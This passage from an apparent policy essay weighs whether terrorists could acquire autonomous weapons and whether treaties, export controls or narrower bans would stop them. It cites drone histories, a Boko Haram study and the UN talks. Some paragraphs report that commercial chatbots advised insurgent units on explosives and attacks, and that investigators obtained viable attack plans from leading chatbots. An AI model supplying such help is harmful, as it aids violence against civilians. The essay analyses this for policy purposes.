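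Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to end the plateau. The war has made capable drones cheaper and easier to use, and has shown how large coordinated attacks can overwhelm defences. They think terrorists will copy these attacks and in time add AI-assisted targeting. But, like Scharre, they found that people still steered most of the drones in Ukraine, so at that point terrorists could mainly learn from the war how to use piloted drones in large numbers.

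Later events, including the mosque strike in El Fasher and recent drone plots by lone attackers and small cells, support part of the forecast. *Our military must counter Boko Haram's drone threats swiftly*, an undated editorial from the Nigerian station Trust Radio, describes a marked rise in drone attacks on soldiers, though an editorial calling for action is weak evidence of a trend. These events suggest that drone use is growing and perhaps becoming deadlier, but they are not evidence of a move to autonomous weapons, which would be the more important change.

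### Slow adoption of AI, and an exception

Terrorists' use of other kinds of AI can also help us judge how fast they might take up autonomous weapons. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025), David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, found that terrorists had been slow to adopt generative AI, which produces text and images. He saw scattered experiments, mostly in propaganda. For example, the Islamic State's Khorasan branch made AI-generated news bulletins in early 2024, but the format never became routine. In the few violent incidents where an attacker had used AI, he did not see it provide any ability that would have been hard to get another way.

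Wells then compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had quickly started using AI for fraud. The comparison weakens some skeptical explanations of why terrorists have been slower. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so lack of money or skill can't explain much of the difference. Old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI too, which suggests that a group's age isn't the obstacle. Wells suggests that ideology may hold some terrorists back, and that others may be content with the methods they have.

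Ten months later Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that both main factions had created units that put questions to commercial chatbots and turned the answers into advice for commanders. The units had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up the hierarchy. Foreign trainers, some with links to the Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps, and 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that a former commander recalled first seeing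 OpenAI's logo at a training session.

Juelich's evidence mostly covers 2023 and 2024, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, so these units already existed when Wells wrote. He relied on public cases, and outsiders can find little evidence of a unit in a Nigerian camp. He seems to have underestimated at least one group.

How much the units achieved is less clear. The evidence is former members' recollections of more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller teams. HSToday notes that the study does not measure AI's contribution or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Boko Haram also has a reputation for being unusually adaptable, so its case may be exceptional, though Juelich thinks the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates.

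The study gives mixed support to Horowitz's theory. Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s, and an insurgency of that age should have trouble creating new units, budgets and rules, yet it did so within a few years. A defender of the theory could answer that old groups are good at adopting improvements that fit their existing hierarchy, such as a chatbot that advises commanders. The role of outside teachers is what Horowitz would expect, as the group valued having someone explain the software in person even though it was made for the general public. Boko Haram's Islamic State faction had gained drone skills in a similar way, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Islamic State in West Africa Province Is Growing in Strength*.

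AI might also reduce the need for practice. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). If chatbots can spare a group some failed experiments, a cell without territory is at less of a disadvantage. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from four leading chatbots. However, plans are the part of the knowledge that is easiest to convey in writing. Neither the report nor the interviews settle the more important question for skeptics, which is whether chatbots can also teach the part that comes from practice.

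None of this is direct evidence about autonomous weapons. ASIS International reports that some former members said AI had helped them make better armed drones, but they were describing help with design, not drones that pick their own targets. A group can subscribe to a chatbot by the month, but to build an autonomous weapon it would have to make software work reliably on a flying machine, which takes hardware and outdoor trials.

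### Who could manage it

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage's history of terrorist drones, which runs to the end of 2024, includes no confirmed case of an armed group using a weapon that chose its own target. Hamas's Zouari drones, which can circle before they strike, may come closest, but Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage do not report that software selected the targets. A first case might be hard to recognise, because investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a pilot, a preset route or software directed the drone. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence that such weapons have been rare than that no group has tried one.

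The theory barely applies to lone attackers, who have no organisation to change. They struggle because one person must do all the building and testing without a teacher. Scharre's concession about home-built weapons suggests that a gifted engineer could still produce a crude one. A small cell can divide the work and may find the money, but it is unlikely to have a safe place to practise. It could get help from a larger network, as Boko Haram did, but this would increase the risk of discovery.

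Insurgent armies that hold territory have already shown they can do most of what the skeptics consider difficult. The Islamic State ran a procurement network and a weapons programme, and Boko Haram built technical units around a new technology. Such groups are held back mainly by the engineering, which will get easier as commercial products improve. Losing territory would make it harder for them to acquire the weapons.

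State-backed groups can skip much of the learning, because a sponsor can supply skilled people along with the weapons. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent HTS about 150 drones and some 20 experienced operators in late 2024 to help it fight the Syrian government.

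## Whether a ban would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists

A group that cannot build an autonomous weapon may still be able to buy one, steal one or get one from a friendly government. Supporters of a ban hope to cut off that supply. Skeptics think a ban would restrain the wrong people, and their argument has four steps:

1. Treaties bind governments.
2. Terrorists ignore treaties.
3. The parts of a crude autonomous weapon are civilian products that anyone can buy.
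4. A ban would therefore disarm the governments that obey it and leave terrorists unaffected.

The first three steps show that a ban would not stop every acquisition, which almost everyone in the debate accepts. Step 4 is the stronger claim that a ban would not reduce acquisition, and it doesn't follow from the first three. Terrorists ignore the laws on explosives too, but those laws still make military explosives hard to get, because manufacturers and dealers obey them.

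Step 1 is also too simple. The laws of war bind rebel armies as well as governments. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), repeats that these laws apply in civil wars and impose duties on individuals. Weapons treaties also reach private citizens through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires member states to criminalize violations. Criminal penalties would hardly deter someone planning a massacre, but they could deter the engineers, brokers or factory owners whose help he needs. How much help he needs depends on where he gets the weapon.

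### Weapons built from civilian parts

The skeptics' argument is strongest for home-built weapons. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, Russell sees no obvious way to stop people from making and using these weapons in small numbers. He writes that once somebody adapts civilian software to kill, nobody will be able to stop the code from spreading.

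Russell still sees little difference between a few autonomous weapons and a few piloted ones. With either, he expects the death toll of an atrocity to rise from the tens to the hundreds, though he doesn't explain that estimate. He makes an exception for assassination, which could become a bigger problem because an autonomous weapon has no radio link to jam or trace.

He thinks governments can do more to stop a group from amassing very large numbers of weapons. He wants makers of civilian drones to check who their customers are, use software to keep the drones out of certain areas, and fit hardware kill switches. Intelligence agencies would look for people who stockpile components or set up assembly lines. He cites the limits on how much uranium a private person may own and the checks that stop industrial chemicals from going into weapons.

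These measures would do little to stop a lone attacker, who looks like any other customer when he buys one drone. They are more likely to stop someone who needs thousands, although the Islamic State's front companies bought drones from ordinary suppliers for years. Governments could impose all of these measures without banning any weapon, so they are a stronger argument for regulating the drone trade than for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

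### Weapons on the market

A ban could do more to restrict finished weapons. Russell argues that there is no point in policing camera drones if a group can get a military weapon straight from the manufacturer. His example is the Kargu, a small drone with a 1.1-kilogram warhead. The Turkish company STM announced the drone in 2017 and advertised it as capable of autonomous attack and face recognition. Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that customers could buy as many as they could afford. According to UN investigators, Kargus reached Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo, and Russell writes that non-state actors received them.

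The Libyan case is less clear than Russell suggests. Forces on the side of Libya's UN-recognised government, which had militias fighting alongside it, used the drones, and the investigators did not establish that the drones were choosing their own targets at the time. The embargo was also legally binding, and it failed. Russell could answer that an embargo only forbids shipping a weapon to one country, while a ban on production would leave nothing to ship, but that works only if the producing country joins. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the expert group's September 2026 session that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

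A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave armies with huge stocks of remotely piloted drones, which a group might steal and convert with new software. Russell therefore proposes designing piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. This would make conversion much harder, but armies want terminal guidance to counter jamming and are unlikely to give it up to guard against theft.

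In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, also from 2022, Russell describes a narrower ban that supporters and opponents discussed at a meeting at Max Tegmark's house in late 2019. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, ruling out small ones made to kill people but allowing autonomous tanks and submarines. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A minimum size fits the fear of terrorism better than a total ban does, because it covers the weapons that one attacker could launch by the thousand. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit and a black market to emerge.

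### Export controls

Philip Chertoff, then a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, made the most detailed proposal aimed specifically at terrorists. *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) suggested adding military autonomous weapons and their critical components to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement. About forty countries agree on these lists, which cover weapons and sensitive technologies that companies may export only with a licence. The proposal would let states keep their autonomous weapons, which Chertoff thought they would refuse to give up.

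In response to the objection that terrorists will simply modify civilian drones, Chertoff argued that groups can easily buy the parts but lack the tacit knowledge to turn them into a sophisticated weapon. Islamic State hackers, for example, mostly bought their tools on the dark web because they were bad at writing them. Groups that can't build a weapon have to get it from someone else, and export controls can restrict that supply.

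Skeptics will find it hard to argue both that terrorists lack the skill to build autonomous weapons and that controls wouldn't keep the weapons from them. If terrorists lack the skill, they depend on suppliers, and controls on suppliers should work fairly well. If they can easily build the weapons from civilian parts, controls won't achieve much, but lack of skill isn't much protection either. A skeptic can reconcile the two arguments by saying that groups can build crude weapons but not good ones. That is probably true, but controls would then still help keep the good ones out of reach.

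A plan similar to Chertoff's went wrong in 2013, when the Wassenaar countries tried to control surveillance software and worded the rule so broadly that it threatened ordinary computer-security research. They did not agree on a set of corrections until December 2017. Chertoff thinks military autonomous weapons would be easier to define. He also argued in 2018 that few countries outside the arrangement or its allied controls were developing them, but that argument looks weaker now. China, which makes most of the world's civilian drones, and Iran are not members. Russia is a member and can block changes because the group decides by consensus.

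Chertoff compared such controls to overlapping sieves, each of which catches some of what the others miss. Safer storage is another such control. The 2025 draft says states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time or can disable or destroy themselves. The drafters meant this to protect civilians in war, but it would also make a stolen weapon less useful to the thief. None of these measures would stop a government that wants to arm a group.

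### State sponsors

Since 2001 the UN Security Council has required every state to stop the supply of weapons to terrorists, and since 2015 it has had an arms embargo on the Houthis. Iran armed the Houthis despite both rules. A government that ignores those rules would probably ignore a ban on autonomous weapons too, if it signed one. Sponsors unlike Iran are also a concern. Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent drones and operators to HTS in 2024, when the Security Council still listed that group as terrorist.

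Fear of the consequences seems to restrain state sponsors of terrorism more than law does. Syria's government had a large chemical arsenal and was a close ally of Hezbollah, yet nobody has confirmed that it gave the group a chemical weapon. Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, so membership can't explain its earlier restraint. The government more likely feared retaliation and did not want to lose control of the weapons.

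Those fears did not stop Iran from supplying long-range drones and missiles, and a sponsor would probably see a crude autonomous drone as little different. A sponsor might be more reluctant to supply a weapon that other governments viewed the way they view nerve gas. A ban could help create that stigma even if the sponsor never signed it. This is the strongest argument that a ban would influence sponsors, but it is speculative and applies only to weapons terrible enough to be compared with nerve gas.

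### Chemical weapons and landmines

Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have been quite effective with governments, partly because the bans are morally simple. Their record with terrorists and insurgents is more mixed.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Islamic State used chemical weapons long after the treaty took effect, so the treaty did not prevent terrorists from making their own. Making them was very hard, however. Chertoff points out that the group was drawing on almost two decades of work by Iraqi militants.

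The convention did more to keep factory-made weapons from terrorists. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, so there are far fewer shells to steal. Old stockpiles are dangerous, as Iraqi insurgents showed in 2004 when they used a sarin shell from Saddam Hussein's arsenal in a roadside bomb, apparently without knowing what was in it.

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans antipersonnel landmines, had a similar effect. The legal trade in these mines nearly disappeared, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Many armed groups responded by making their own. In several recent years, the annual *Landmine Monitor* has found that improvised mines caused more casualties than factory-made ones. Yet dozens of armed groups have signed an anti-mine pledge organised by Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation. Step 2 of the skeptics' argument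 is therefore false for some insurgents, who may want recognition or local people's goodwill, though it remains true of groups that set out to murder civilians.

Neither history proves that a treaty reduced the total harm done by armed groups. Chemical terrorism was rare before the convention too, and some groups that could no longer buy mines made more of their own. But finished weapons became scarcer in both cases, which is evidence against the claim that a ban has no effect on what such groups can get.

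The comparisons fit different kinds of autonomous weapon. In the 2021 podcast, Kallenborn called landmines a very simplistic form of autonomy, since they react to whoever steps on them. A crude home-built drone resembles an improvised mine because both need only common parts. The miniature weapon in *Slaughterbots* is more like a nerve agent, because making it would take specialised industry. However, the chemical comparison fails for materials, because inspectors can concentrate on a limited list of chemicals, while the cameras, motors and processors in a drone are also in millions of ordinary products, and anyone can copy software.

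### Whether governments would give the weapons up

A ban can cut off terrorists' supply of autonomous weapons only if the countries that make the weapons accept it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (October 2022), a CNAS report, Scharre and his colleague Megan Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control and concluded that success depends on whether states want the restriction and whether it is feasible. States are more willing to give up a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. A restriction is more feasible if it draws a clear line, if states can check that others are complying, and if only a few countries have to cooperate.

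Autonomous weapons as a whole are poor candidates for a ban. Militaries value them, many countries can make them, and an inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a ban on all military AI is infeasible but narrower limits may work. Small autonomous weapons designed to kill people are better candidates, because they seem more horrible and inspectors could check a limit on size more easily than a limit on software.

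Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a similar distinction when he answered skeptics in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Some skeptics thought autonomous weapons were inevitable, or a minor problem compared with other threats to humanity. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Aguirre replied that arms control has worked before and should begin with weapons like those in the film, which major powers don't much need.

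Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army. He supposes that mass production could cut the price of a small killer drone to $100. If half of them failed, and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Every figure here is a guess, and the price assumes a factory that no terrorist group could run. Aguirre expects such a weapon to come from a major military, which could develop one within a few years. That is why he thinks a treaty among states would also protect against terrorists.

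A commenter on the essay raised much the same objections as Scharre had to the film, and added that three years after its release nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. If he is right, governments could easily agree to a ban, but it would prevent very little. Aguirre's argument is strongest if governments want the weapon enough to build it when nothing forbids it, but not so much that they would refuse to give it up.

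Biological weapons were once in that position, and Aguirre told the commenter that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better model than the landmine treaty. Russell tells the history in his 2022 essay. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. The convention later banned them internationally, but it didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

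### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. Terrorism has been a minor topic in these talks. Chertoff found that only a few delegations mentioned terrorists at the April 2018 session. One was Germany, which warned that autonomous weapons could worsen the threat of terrorism.

The draft of December 2025 never mentions terrorists or non-state groups, but two of its provisions would affect them. One would prohibit states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. The other would require states to prevent and suppress violations of international law by people under their jurisdiction. Even the first is much weaker than a ban on all autonomous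 weapons, since a state could still make and sell any weapon that it considered capable of lawful use.

On 3 September 2026 the chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing from the draft because delegations could not agree on how binding its wording should be. A United Nations transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers and the risk of diversion. Delegates left manufacturing, transfers and diversion for later, although these subjects matter most for keeping the weapons from terrorists.

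On 21 November, governments agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating such rules, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (*Science Diplomat*, November 2026) reports that the legal force of the eventual text is undecided, so any agreement reached in 2028 could be non-binding.

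Other forums deal with armed groups more directly. In August, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2026) urged members of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, to pay attention to the spread of drones among criminals. It cited the Comando Vermelho, a Brazilian gang that had dropped explosives on police. Its warning was about drones in general, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a drone that a gang member steers.

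Many supporters of a ban have reasons unrelated to terrorism. The International Committee of the Red Cross told governments before the September session that it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC 2026). Others object to letting a machine decide to kill, or fear that nobody will answer for its mistakes. Aguirre worries most that rival states' weapons will start a war by reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. He points out that Scharre, in his doctoral dissertation, also thought widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability, and recommended regulation.
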